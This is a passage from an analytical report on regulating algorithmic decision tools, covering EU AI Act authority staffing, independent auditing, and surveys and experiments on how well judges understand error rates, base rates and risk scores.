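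According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 70 requires these national authorities to have enough permanently available staff with an "in-depth understanding" of AI technologies, data and data computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. The European Commission's *Article 70* adds in its summary that member states must check every year whether the authorities need more resources. The list does not name statistics, so an authority could hire excellent computer scientists and lawyers and still have nobody who would notice that a positive predictive value was calculated on a test set with extra fraud cases.

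Developers of high-risk systems must give the authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, remotely where appropriate. A statistician with the test data and the tool's scores could calculate every error rate for each group recorded in the data, check for leakage, and try other thresholds.

Source code is harder to get. An authority must explain why it needs the code to check compliance, and must first have tried testing based on the data and documents, or found it insufficient. Testing first suits disputes about accuracy and bias, but an authority that suspects a rare programming error, as with DNA software, may have to explain why ordinary tests would not find it.

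### Expert help and missing authorities

A national authority without enough experts can ask for help from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission chooses the members for their up-to-date scientific or technical expertise. They must be independent of AI developers and publish a declaration of their interests. Member states may have to pay them. The panel mainly advises the EU's AI Office on general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks. An authority that wants someone to validate a benefits tool may therefore have to compete for the experts' time.

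Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office supervises many systems built on general-purpose models if the same company or corporate group makes both the model and the system. It will normally supervise a language-model company that sells its own tool for ranking job applicants, while a national authority will supervise a start-up that builds a similar product on another company's model. Employers who buy either product usually remain under national supervision. Two nearly identical tools could therefore get different levels of scrutiny if one authority has better staff than the other.

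The AI Office can inspect premises, order companies to explain their systems, and appoint outside experts and auditors. It can also recover its costs from companies that break the rules. The amendments say the Commission should give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but they do not specify how many.

Many countries missed the deadline for naming their authorities. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states. In June 2026 artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that follows the law, listed nine countries that had named both required authorities, 12 that had made some progress and six that had named neither. Naming an authority is much easier than hiring people who can examine a training set, so these counts probably make the member states look better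 prepared than they were.

The delay until December 2027 gives regulators time to recruit staff and to practise, for example by testing tools that public bodies already use. An authority that waits for its first formal case will have to learn how to examine data while a company's lawyers dispute its work.

### In-house staff or paid auditors

A small agency cannot test every hiring tool in a city, so it makes sense to use outside auditors. They can serve many clients and specialise in work that an agency would do only occasionally. But the companies that profit from the tools pay for the audits.

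An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to please the client. New York's rule excludes auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor. It can look for one who will exclude small groups, pool the data in a way that helps the company, or measure only the stage of hiring where the results look best. The rule permits many of these choices, so even an honest auditor may prefer the ones that clients like.

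Auditors also depend on the client for data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say that their own clients have been committed to compliance, but they still want a safeguard against dishonest reporting. They propose that regulators choose a small share of audited systems and examine them fully by running the tool with its developers and the auditor. Their admission that an audit may need checking is more persuasive because they sell audits themselves.

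Even a small number of random checks would be informative. If one in five published audits had a serious fault, a random sample of 20 would include at least one faulty audit almost 99% of the time. If the department checked 20 and found no faults, it could conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 14% were faulty. That would be better evidence than the number of complaints. The checks would be less effective as a deterrent, because with 5% of audits checked each year, a company has only about a 23% chance of being checked at least once in five years. The penalty for false data would therefore have to be large. New York's fines go up to $1,500 per violation per day.

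Another option is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. When a system under the AI Office needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw it immediately if the body does it badly. The developer pays for the assessment but cannot choose a lenient assessor. New York could copy this by assigning auditors from an approved list.

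In-house staff may have less experience with a new type of model than a specialist firm, and the companies they regulate can often pay them more. An agency may also fail to use the experts it has, as New York's department did with the technology office. The banking guidance requires expertise, independence, and the power to get something changed. New York's auditors may have the expertise, but they depend on their clients for work and cannot make an employer stop using a tool. The department is independent and can impose fines, but it says it lacks technical skill.

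An agency needs at least a few permanent staff who can recalculate an auditor's figures, choose which systems to examine, and recognise when a problem is beyond their expertise. It can hire outsiders for larger tests, but should choose them itself. For a hiring tool, the staff could begin by asking for the applicant list and scores behind a published impact ratio. They could check in an afternoon whether the ratio was correct and whether it would still look acceptable at the threshold the employer actually used.

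## What surveys show about judges' statistical knowledge

New York City's hiring regulator acknowledged that it had limited technical skill. Judges rarely say this about themselves in rulings, though the majority in *Loomis* came close, so researchers have to ask them. Most surveys ask judges what they think of scientific evidence or how they use it. Very few include questions with right and wrong answers, which are needed to measure what judges know.

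### Sixteen judges out of 400

*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) reports a late-1990s survey of 400 randomly chosen US state court judges about the Daubert factors. The response rate was 71% for a telephone interview and 81% for a second part, which judges could complete by telephone or post.

The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers of expert evidence, whatever the rule in their own state. Moreno's *Eyes Wide Shut* notes that 94% of them said *Daubert* had some or a great deal of value for their decisions. But only 5% (about 20 judges) showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and only 4% (about 16) showed one of error rate.

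A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would show it is wrong. For example, a researcher can test the claim that "30% of people with this score will be arrested within two years" by counting the arrests. The claim that "this tool identifies people who may be at risk" is not falsifiable, because no outcome could contradict it.

The researchers asked judges to explain how they would apply each factor and assessed the explanations, rather than relying on judges to say whether they understood. A judge who said, "I'd want to know how often the test accuses the wrong person and how often it misses the right one," would clearly understand error rates. If another said, "I'd look for a low error rate," that judge might understand the idea or might just be repeating the words. The 4% excludes judges like the second as well as those who were plainly wrong, so some of the other 96% may have understood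 error rates.

An interview is a harsh test in some ways, because the judge has no briefs to read, no expert to question and no official definition of "error rate", since the Supreme Court never gave one. But judges in court also have to react quickly to what they hear. *Up to the courts* (Skene, 2018) quotes a judge who asked an expert for the error rate of his method. The expert said it was zero, because courts had convicted the defendant in every case where he had testified. Besides asking a good question, the judge had to recognize that the convictions weren't evidence that the method worked, since the juries may simply have believed the expert.

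Most of the judges approached would lack a clear understanding of error rates even if everyone who declined to take part had one. If the 400 participants were 71% of those approached, about 163 declined. Counting all 163 as having a clear understanding would bring the share to only 32%.

### How seldom error rates come up

Some of the judges may never have needed the idea. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) reports that over half of them worked in states that followed *Daubert*. The rest had less reason to learn the *Daubert* factors.

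Krafka and colleagues at the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, surveyed all active federal trial judges by post in 1991 and 1998. They got 335 usable replies the first time, a response rate of 65%, and 303 the second time, or 51%. They compared early replies with late ones in the 1998 survey and found no sign that the judges who answered were unusual, though they did not consider this conclusive.

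Most of the questions about admissibility concerned each judge's latest civil trial with expert testimony. In 1998 the judges had limited or excluded some of that testimony in 41% of the trials, up from 25% in 1991. Their most common reasons were that the testimony was irrelevant (47%) or the witness unqualified (42%). They cited an unknown or excessive error rate in at most two of the trials with exclusions (less than 2%).

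In *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox*, Jurs (2015) later asked state judges which Daubert factors they found helpful. He invited 996 judges from the highest trial courts of six states, and 158 (16%) answered every question. The table compares their opinions with the reasons federal judges gave for excluding evidence in 1998.

| Daubert factor | State judges who called it helpful (Jurs) | Trials with exclusions where federal judges cited a problem with it (Krafka and colleagues) |
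|---|---|---|
| General acceptance | 96% | Under 8% |
| Testing | 91% | Under 8% |
| Peer review | 88% | Under 8% |
| Standards | 81% | Not listed |
| Error rate | 70% | Under 2% |

Error rate ranks last in both columns, although 70% is still a large majority. If judges in 2015 understood error rates no better than judges did in the 1990s, most of those who called the factor helpful could not have explained it clearly. The two columns cover different courts, so they can't show that the same judges called the factors helpful and then ignored them.

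Another explanation, which has little to do with what judges know, is that they mostly rule on objections that lawyers raise. The federal judges raised an admissibility problem on their own initiative in only 3% of trials. Two-thirds of the state judges said that lawyers challenged an expert's reliability in no more than 5% of cases with experts. More than 40% of the experts in the federal trials were medical or mental health specialists, and only 0.6% were statisticians. A judge could serve for years without having to decide whether an error rate was too high.

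Krafka and colleagues also surveyed the lead lawyers in the same trials, and 302 of 458 replied. Lawyers and judges agreed that the most frequent problem was experts who became advocates for the side that hired them. On a scale from 1 (very infrequent) to 5 (very frequent), the lawyers gave 3.1 to conflicts between experts that defied "reasoned assessment", and the judges gave 2.8. Judges may underestimate how often they are unable to assess such conflicts. But the lawyers rated ten of the 12 problems as more frequent than the judges did, so they may just have been more inclined to complain.

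### Estimating how often forensic methods fail

A more recent survey gives a better impression of judges. *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (Garrett, Gardner and colleagues, 2021) asked 164 judges from 39 US states to estimate the error rates of common forensic methods. On average, the judges underestimated the rates for most methods, but by much less than lay people, lawyers and even some forensic practitioners did. The judges considered DNA evidence the most reliable, and bite marks and shoeprints the least, which broadly agrees with the research.

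These judges had to show a different skill from the judges in the 2001 study. A judge who has read that bite-mark comparison often fails could give a high estimate without knowing what an error rate is a percentage of. The correct answers are also uncertain for some methods, as the dispute about inconclusive firearms comparisons shows.

The sample probably makes judges look more knowledgeable about statistics than they are. All 164 judges had attended courses at the National Judicial College, and those who choose such courses may be more interested in evidence than their colleagues.

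About 30% of the judges reported more than a week of training on forensic evidence. Garrett and colleagues found no association between a judge's training and how reliable the judge thought the methods were. With 164 judges, however, they could easily have missed a weak association. A correlation below about 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, would not have been distinguishable from chance.

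Judges with more training were more likely to see themselves as gatekeepers, and they reported excluding a larger share of forensic evidence. Training may make judges more willing to exclude evidence, or sceptical judges may choose to take more training. These results do not show that the judges excluded the right evidence, because a judge who becomes stricter with every expert will also exclude some good ones.

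Faigman (2025), in *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy*, calls judges' innumeracy a truism that many scholars have commented on and none refute. He argues that law attracts people who avoid mathematics, and cites figures showing that only 6.6% of US law school applicants in 2023 had majored in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. These figures are weak evidence about statistical knowledge, because they count psychology and economics students as social scientists, and many of those students take statistics courses. The 2021 survey does not refute Faigman's claim, but it suggests that judges can learn which methods are unreliable even if they would struggle to define an error rate.

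### Virginia's sentencing judges

Surveys about algorithms have mostly asked judges for their opinions. The most detailed work comes from Virginia, where the legislature had a commission develop a risk assessment tool for sentencing people convicted of certain drug and property crimes. According to *Assessing Risk*, the goal was to keep the lowest-risk 25% of prison-bound offenders out of prison.

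Monahan, Metz and Garrett surveyed the state's judges in *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing*. Strong majorities agreed that sentencing should consider the risk of reoffending and said that the alternatives to prison in their area were inadequate at best. Most opposed a rule requiring them to give written reasons for refusing a low-risk offender an alternative to prison.

None of these answers shows whether a judge can interpret the score. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) found from sentencing data that judges' use of the tool varied widely. A judge who sends a low-risk offender to prison may have misread the score, or may distrust the tool or know that the local treatment programme is full. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to such a tool, criticises many researchers for assuming without evidence that judges follow scores uncritically.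 The Virginia data support that criticism, but assuming that every judge who departs from a score understands its limits would be just as unjustified.

*Risk and Resources* (Metz, Monahan and colleagues, 2019), a qualitative study of low-level sentencing, came closer to measuring knowledge. Some judges knew the tool and welcomed it, while others knew nothing about what it did or the research behind it. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Virginia Sentencing Commission References Wilson Center Work, UVA Colleagues in Annual Report* nonetheless describes the judges as generally familiar with the tool. Both accounts could be accurate, because a judge who sees the form every week may truthfully say she is familiar with it without knowing who tested the tool or how often offenders it rates low-risk reoffend.

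Some of the confusion was about law rather than statistics. The state's sentencing commission, quoted by the Wilson Center, wrote that judges needed to know that an alternative sentence recommended by the tool complies with the sentencing guidelines. One line on the form could explain this.

### Surveys of chatbot use

The newest surveys cover judges' own use of AI. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 (22%) replied. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, usually for legal research, but only 22% used one weekly or daily.

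The judges' answers about training are more relevant to oversight. About 46% said their court administrators had not offered any AI training, and another 16% were not sure. Three-quarters of those who were offered training attended, so roughly 29% of the judges received it. That training may have covered only how to use an AI research assistant safely. A judge who checks every citation because chatbots invent cases may still be unable to evaluate a validation study of a bail tool.

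The low response rate matters much more here than it did for the 2001 survey. In the new survey, 43 of the 112 judges who replied said they had never used any of the listed AI tools at work. Depending on how the 390 judges who did not reply would have answered, the share of the whole sample who had never used them could be from 9% to 86%. The true figure is probably not near either extreme, but judges who are keen on AI, or strongly opposed to it, may have been more likely to reply. Jaitley and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also received only six replies from appeal judges and treat those as anecdotal.

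A survey's choice of participants can also produce a striking figure. In a report by the National Center for State Courts, every judge who took part used generative AI. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* explains that these judges had been identified as early adopters. Their experience may be useful to other judges, but it does not show how many judges use AI.

### Calibration and fairness measures

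No known survey tests judges on calibration or fairness measures. The closest substitute is the 2001 question about error rates, but many of the judges who answered it have probably retired. *Man and machine* also finds substantial gaps in what researchers know about how judges respond to AI advice, which experiments can address better than surveys.

Asking judges how confident they are would not show how much they know about statistics. A judge who confuses the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong will probably feel confident, because the mistaken reading seems obvious, while one who has learned the difference may feel less sure, having seen how easy it is to get wrong. If many judges are like these two, a survey of confidence could rank judges who know less above those who know more.

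Judges' statistical knowledge is not hard to test, even by telephone. An interviewer could say that a tool flags 5% of honest claimants, then ask whether the share of flagged people who are honest is 5%, 95% or "impossible to say from this figure". The last answer is correct, because the share also depends on the base rate of dishonesty and the tool's sensitivity. Another question could describe a risk score that is calibrated for both men and women, and ask whether it must wrongly flag the same share of harmless men as of harmless women. The correct answer is no, which a judge could give without knowing the term "calibration" or doing any arithmetic.

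## Experiments on how judges use statistics and risk scores

To study how judges use statistics, researchers randomly assign them to read versions of a case that differ in one detail, then compare their decisions. If the groups are large and their decisions clearly differ, that detail is probably the cause. Most of these experiments use invented cases. A few studies follow real defendants, so wrong decisions have consequences, but researchers have much less control.

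### Sound and unsound research

Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, tested whether judges can tell good research from bad, as *Daubert* requires. Each judge read a description of an expert's study. The researchers varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the study and how well the expert had designed it. Some versions lacked a control group, some let the experimenter's expectations influence the results, and others had a confound, which is a difference between the groups other than the one under study. For example, if a benefits office tries out a fraud tool in the same month that it hires ten more investigators, the new investigators are a confound.

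Only 17% of the judges said they would admit the evidence, and neither the quality of the study nor whether it had been published made a difference. A judge who rejects most studies excludes sound evidence along with the flawed. Judges with scientific training rated the sound study higher than untrained judges did, and the confounded study lower, but training made no difference to their ratings of the studies with the other two flaws.

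The judges' decisions were also related to how well they thought cross-examination and opposing experts would expose flaws. Some may therefore have considered whether a bad study's flaws would come out at trial, rather than whether the study was bad. The difference between trained and untrained judges is weaker evidence than the rest, because the researchers did not randomly assign the training.

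### The falling barrel

Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges for *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001). In one problem, which they reprint in *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), a barrel fell while workers were hoisting it into a warehouse and injured a passer-by. Workers at this warehouse secure barrels negligently once in 1,000 times. A negligently secured barrel breaks loose 90% of the time, and a safely secured one 1% of the time. The judges chose one of four ranges for the probability that negligence caused the accident.

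The answer is 8.3%, because in 100,000 hoists about 90 negligently secured barrels and 999 safely secured ones would fall. About 40% of the judges chose the correct range, 0–25%. Another 40% or so chose 76–100%, probably because they committed the prosecutor's fallacy and took the 90% figure as the answer.

Guthrie and colleagues call the judges' performance admirable compared with doctors, fewer than 20% of whom solved a nearly identical medical problem. However, a judge who guessed had a one in four chance of choosing the right range. The facts in the judges' problem also come from *Byrne v. Boadle*, an 1863 English case that lawyers know for letting courts infer negligence from the accident itself. Some judges may have remembered the case and skipped the arithmetic. A judge who habitually does that would still misread a flag for a rare kind of fraud.

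A number can also influence judges who know they should ignore it. In another experiment Guthrie and colleagues describe, 75 judges decided how much to award a teacher who had lost his right arm in a road accident. About half read that his lawyer had demanded $10 million at a failed settlement conference. The others read only that he wanted a significant payment. The median award was $1 million among judges who saw the demand and $700,000 among those who did not, and the averages were $2.2 million and $808,000.

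This result casts some doubt on *State v. Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court accepted the trial judge's word that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The judge may have been sincere, but people are bad at recognizing what influenced them. A risk score might have less effect than a demand for damages, though, because sentencing judges have a range of usual sentences to compare it with.

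### Percentages and counts of people

In *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence*, Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2003) tested whether legal decision-makers do better when experts present statistics as counts of people. They gave 127 advanced law students and 27 professional jurists in Germany two realistic rape case files each. In one file, the victim had identified the defendant before a DNA test matched him. In the other, police had found the defendant by searching a DNA database. Each participant read one file with the expert's figures in percentages and the other with the same figures as counts.

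| | In percentages | In counts |
|---|---|---|
| Men who fit the description | 10 million | 10 million |
| Men who have the DNA profile found at the scene | 0.0001% | About 10 |
| Men with the profile whom the test would match | Practically all | Practically all |
| Men without the profile whom the test would match by mistake | 0.001% | About 100 of the other 9,999,990 |

The test matched the defendant. Participants had to estimate the probability that he really had the profile and the probability that the trace came from him. According to the counts, about 110 men would match and ten of them have the profile, so the first probability is 10 in 110, or 9%. Only one man left the trace, so the second is 1 in 110, or 0.9%. The percentages lead to the same answers, but the reader has to notice that the two small percentages apply to different groups of men and multiply each by the size of its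 group.

When the statistics were given as counts, about 40% to 50% of the students and 70% to 75% of the jurists answered correctly. When they were given as percentages, one student and a few jurists did. Most of the others subtracted one of the percentages from 100%, which gave answers such as 99.999%, or repeated a number from the testimony. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain these errors, since most participants spent about two hours on the files, and paying some students for correct answers did not help. Half of the participants read the version with counts first and still failed with percentages, so they understood the case they were reading better with counts but did not learn the method.

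The format also affected verdicts. In every version of the experiment, participants who read percentages voted guilty 50% to 100% more often than those who read counts. Voting guilty was a serious mistake in the database case, because there was little evidence against the defendant apart from a match that about 110 men would share.

Fewer guilty verdicts were less clearly an improvement in the other case. The answer of 1 in 110 is based on the assumption that all ten million men were equally likely to have left the trace. If the victim has already picked out the defendant, the defendant is much more likely than a random man to be the source, so the probability should be higher.

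David Kaye, the journal's editor, who later co-wrote the US judges' statistics chapter, raised another objection in his preface to the issue. Participants given counts were told how many men would match correctly and how many by mistake, so they only had to divide. Those given percentages had to work out both numbers first. In his view, the experiment did not show whether writing "1 in a million" instead of "0.0001%" would help by itself. This limits what the result shows about psychology, but it matters less to a court, because a judge can order an expert to do the multiplication in advance.

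*Communicating statistical information* (Hoffrage et al., 2000) recommends the same approach for medicine and education. For a benefits tool, the expert would report that "of 585 people flagged, 90 had committed fraud". The counts have to describe the people the tool now scores, not a test set with extra fraud cases.

A party can also choose a wording that suits its case. Lindsey and colleagues describe an experiment by Jonathan Koehler in which mock jurors considered a match that one person in 1,000 would share. Some read that the suspect had a 0.1% probability of matching if he was not the source, and most of them were 99% certain that he was the source. Others read that one in 1,000 people in Houston who were not the source would also match, and more than a third of them were 99% certain that he was not the source. The two wordings give the same information, so a judge who hears only one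 should ask for the other.

### Whether people understand fairness measures

No experiment like these seems to have tested judges on fairness measures. Saha, Schumann and colleagues tested American adults instead in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020), with 147 people in a first survey and 349 in a second. Each person in the second survey read about one rule for fair hiring, with examples and pictures. The rule for equal false positive rates required that unqualified men and unqualified women be equally likely to get an offer. Other participants read about equal selection rates, equal false negative rates, or equal rates of both errors. Everyone then answered questions about what their rule allowed.

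The average score was 53%. Seven of the nine original questions offered only two answers, so people could have earned much of that score by guessing. Those with a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than those who had not finished high school, after adjusting for which rule they had read. People found equal false negative rates hardest, scoring 11 points lower than on equal selection rates. In hiring, a false negative is a qualified applicant who is turned down, and several people could not see why that would happen at all. The ranking of the rules is uncertain because five of the nine questions about equal false negative rates gave inconsistent results, and Saha and colleagues had to drop them.

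In the first survey, people who felt confident about the rule tended to score higher. In the second, confidence was unrelated to the score, which is another reason not to measure judges' knowledge by asking how confident they are.

People who understood their rule better liked it slightly less. If an agency asks the public to approve a fairness rule, some of the support could therefore come from people who misunderstand it. However, the correlation was only 0.11, so understanding explained about 1% of the variation in how much people liked the rule.

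### The same score for a poor and a richer defendant

A judge can understand a score correctly and still apply it unevenly. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to sentence a man convicted of a drug offence. In some versions, he was a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school. In others, he was a computer technician with a degree. Half of the versions included a risk assessment, which was identical for both men. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice decision making* gives the probability that a judge would send him to jail or prison:

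| | No risk assessment | With risk assessment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 points |
| Richer defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 points |

Skeem and colleagues suggest that judges without a score thought mainly about blame and treated poverty as a partial excuse, while the score led other judges to think about future crime and treat poverty as a sign of danger. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not measure what the judges were thinking.

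If the four groups were about the same size, each change has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points, so each on its own is close to what chance could produce. The reversal is more convincing because the effect of the score differed by 30.5 points between the two men, with a standard error of about 11.

Averaged over both defendants, judges chose incarceration 53% of the time with or without the score. Someone who saw only this average would have concluded that the score had no effect. Skeem and colleagues chose an offence for which either probation or incarceration was reasonable. They warn that the effect is probably weaker in real courtrooms, where judges meet the defendant and know more about the case.

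### A randomised trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, ran an experiment on real cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. At an arrested person's first hearing there, a judge chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. The researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge received the PSA's scores and a recommendation based on them. They calculated the recommendation in the other cases too, but did not show it to the judge. Their interim data cover 1,891 cases.

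| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge made the same choice as the PSA in 70% of the cases where the judge could not see its recommendation (first column). Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18, to roughly three-quarters. A court that wants to know how much officials rely on a tool should be wary of a vendor's "compliance rate", since most of the agreement might have occurred without the tool.

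The recommendation moved some decisions towards cash bail and others away from it, so the share of defendants with cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2% without the PSA and 25.6% with it.

To judge whether the score improved decisions, the researchers had to deal with selective labels, since nobody sees how defendants with cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random selection solves much of this problem. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Without the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 750, and 600 of them behave well. With the score, the judge again gives signature bonds to 750, but 620 behave well. Because the groups were chosen at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond, even though nobody knows that number. If 20 more of them got signature bonds in the second group, 20 fewer must have got cash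 bail unnecessarily. In that group, 20 fewer people also misbehaved on a signature bond, so the score would have prevented 40 mistakes in total.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no such improvement. The share of wrong decisions was the same with and without the PSA. *Man and machine* reports that this held across sex and race. Nobody seems to have checked whether it also held across levels of wealth, where Skeem and colleagues found their reversal.

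The trial could have missed a small benefit. If about 30% of decisions in each group were wrong, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 percentage points. The trial also took place in one county, and the researchers present these interim results as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final findings.

The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had followed the PSA's recommendation every time. No group of defendants was treated that way, so they could calculate only a range for the number of mistakes, as in the earlier examples. Even so, the PSA alone would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge about missed court dates and violent arrests, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who would have behaved well. An unnamed large language model also did worse than the judge, but it dates from 2024 or earlier.

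The fault may lie in the formula the county uses to turn scores into recommendations, rather than in the scores themselves. The formula called for cash bail in about 36% of cases. Raising its thresholds would produce fewer unnecessary recommendations of cash bail from the same scores, but would also miss more cases where cash bail was needed.

### Before and after a tool arrives

Most evidence from real courts comes from comparing decisions before and after officials introduced a risk assessment tool. According to *Man and machine*, a 2019 review by Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 studies and found that incarceration fell after courts or agencies adopted these tools, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If half of offenders went to prison before, about 39% would afterwards. Reoffending also fell slightly. But Viljoen and colleagues rated more than half of the studies as having a serious risk of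 bias. A county that adopts a risk tool often also has a new policy of locking up fewer people, and that policy could reduce incarceration even if no one used the scores.

Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia's sentencing tool, which the state introduced in 2003. They examined where judges departed from its recommendations and estimated the effects of full compliance, assuming that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. *Man and machine* reports their estimate that following every recommendation would have shortened sentences and reduced incarceration, but slightly increased reoffending. The legislature wanted roughly this trade-off.

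Judges made many exceptions to the tool's advice, and its influence declined over time. They were more lenient than it advised towards some defendants, depending on age, marital status and employment, and harsher towards black defendants. If judges had always followed the tool, the biggest change would have been a relative increase in incarceration for people under 23.

A judge who spares a 20-year-old from prison may know that young people reoffend more often. Many people also think the young are less to blame for their crimes, so a judge may accept the tool's risk estimate but depart from its recommendation because he or she thinks a sentence should also reflect blame. An agency that counts every departure as an error will overlook this reason for departing.

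The departures by race are harder to defend because they suggest prejudice. Yet Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance with the tool's recommendations might have slightly increased racial disparities. The tool may have recommended prison more often for black defendants, in which case full compliance would have removed the disparity caused by judges' departures but increased the disparity caused by the tool.

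### When an override is a mistake

Judges sometimes override an algorithm because of information it lacks, and sometimes because of information that does not predict anything. *Man and machine* describes how Angelova and colleagues (2025) distinguished these cases by comparing the results of 62 pretrial judges' overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved. The courts assigned cases at random, so each judge saw similar defendants. The judges who did better than the algorithm were less likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, or whose case file described aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a good predictor of misconduct. The sample is too small to show how common each type of judge is.

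The 2018 bail study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which compared strict and lenient judges as described earlier, also found that judges made systematic mistakes. They released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offences and jailing low-risk people accused of serious ones. The additional people jailed by stricter judges came from the whole range of predicted risk, not just from the riskiest defendants whom lenient judges released. The researchers estimated that their algorithm could reduce crime, which in this study mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

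These estimates differ from the result of the Dane County trial, where the judge did better than the PSA alone. This may be because Kleinberg and colleagues used a machine-learned model, whereas the PSA is a simple checklist. Their estimates also depend on assumptions about defendants whom even the lenient judges detained, and the two courts may have had different kinds of judges. An algorithm's better performance than judges in one city is therefore poor evidence that a different tool should overrule a judge elsewhere.

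These studies offer little evidence that judges will follow whatever a computer advises. Laypeople in laboratory experiments were not easily swayed either. In one experiment cited in *Man and machine*, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. However, resisting an algorithm's advice does not prove that a person has good judgment.

### From understanding to better decisions

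The experiments with counts show that the way statistics are presented can greatly improve comprehension, at least for problems with a correct numerical answer, but they do not show that people who understand the statistics make better decisions about real defendants. Lindsey and colleagues came closest to testing this because they recorded both estimates and verdicts, but their cases had no known truth about guilt, so the verdicts could not be checked.

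In field studies such as the one in Dane County, researchers could measure whether decisions improved, but they did not test what the judge understood about the PSA. The Dane County judge may have understood it well and found that it added little to the file, or may have misread it. Training could help only if the judge misread it.

A trial could measure both how well judges understand a risk score and how their decisions turn out. Some judges would see the PSA's usual score, and others would see a count, such as "of 100 released people with this score, 31 missed a court date". The researchers could ask all the judges a few questions about what the figure means, and then follow the defendants. To detect a fall in wrong decisions from 30% to 27% with reasonable certainty, the trial would need about 7,000 cases, nearly four times as many as in the interim data from Dane County.

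Even that trial would study how judges use a score, not how they review a tool. To test how well judges review a tool, researchers could give them two validation reports, one sound and one with a hidden flaw, such as a test set with far more fraud cases than occur in practice, and see whether they treat the two differently. Kovera and McAuliff ran this kind of experiment with psychological research in 2000, but there appears to be no comparable experiment with algorithmic decision tools.

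## Training and reference works for judges and officials

A judge can notice that a validation report used a test set with too many fraud cases only if someone has explained why that matters. US federal judges can look for an explanation in the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center produces with the National Academies, a scientific advisory body. The fourth edition (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) came out on 31 December 2025 and has new guides to eyewitness identification, computer science and artificial intelligence. The Center distributes printed copies to the federal judiciary.

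The AI guide is the chapter by Baker and Hobart, who both teach law. They want judges to know good questions to ask rather than how to code. This aim is sensible as long as the questions lead to the figures a judge needs.

### The four question sets

Judges, in their view, should be able to answer four sets of questions about any AI system:

- How is someone using it or proposing to use it, and did its developers design it for that purpose?
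- Does the judge or jury understand its strengths, limits and risks, such as bias?
- Is it authentic, relevant, reliable and material, and do the Constitution, the statutes and the rules of evidence allow its use?
- Did an algorithm, a person or both make any judicial decision, and does the record allow an appeal court to review it?

The question about the developers' purpose is a useful addition, since the use of COMPAS at sentencing would have failed that test. *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges* (Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt, 2023) contains an earlier version of the list, without this question in the first set. It also told judges to ask for an AI's "variance rate", meaning how often it gives a wrong result. To a statistician, variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is, so an expert could have given a truthful answer that had nothing to do with mistakes.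 The Manual changed the term to "error rate".

Longer lists follow the four sets. One, on bias, has 19 entries, and the false positive and false negative rates come 16th. In another, Baker and Hobart suggest asking how these rates "relate to the case at hand". That may be the best question in the chapter, but they don't explain how to answer it.

The chapter is much better on how data can mislead, and a judge can use its examples without any mathematics. One is a hiring tool that sorted applicants by whether they had replaced their computer's default web browser. The employer wanted people who were good with technology, but the tool screened out older applicants. Another is software that predicts where crime will happen. Police send more patrols to those places and make more arrests there, and the extra arrests make the predictions look accurate.

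### Applying the Daubert factors to software

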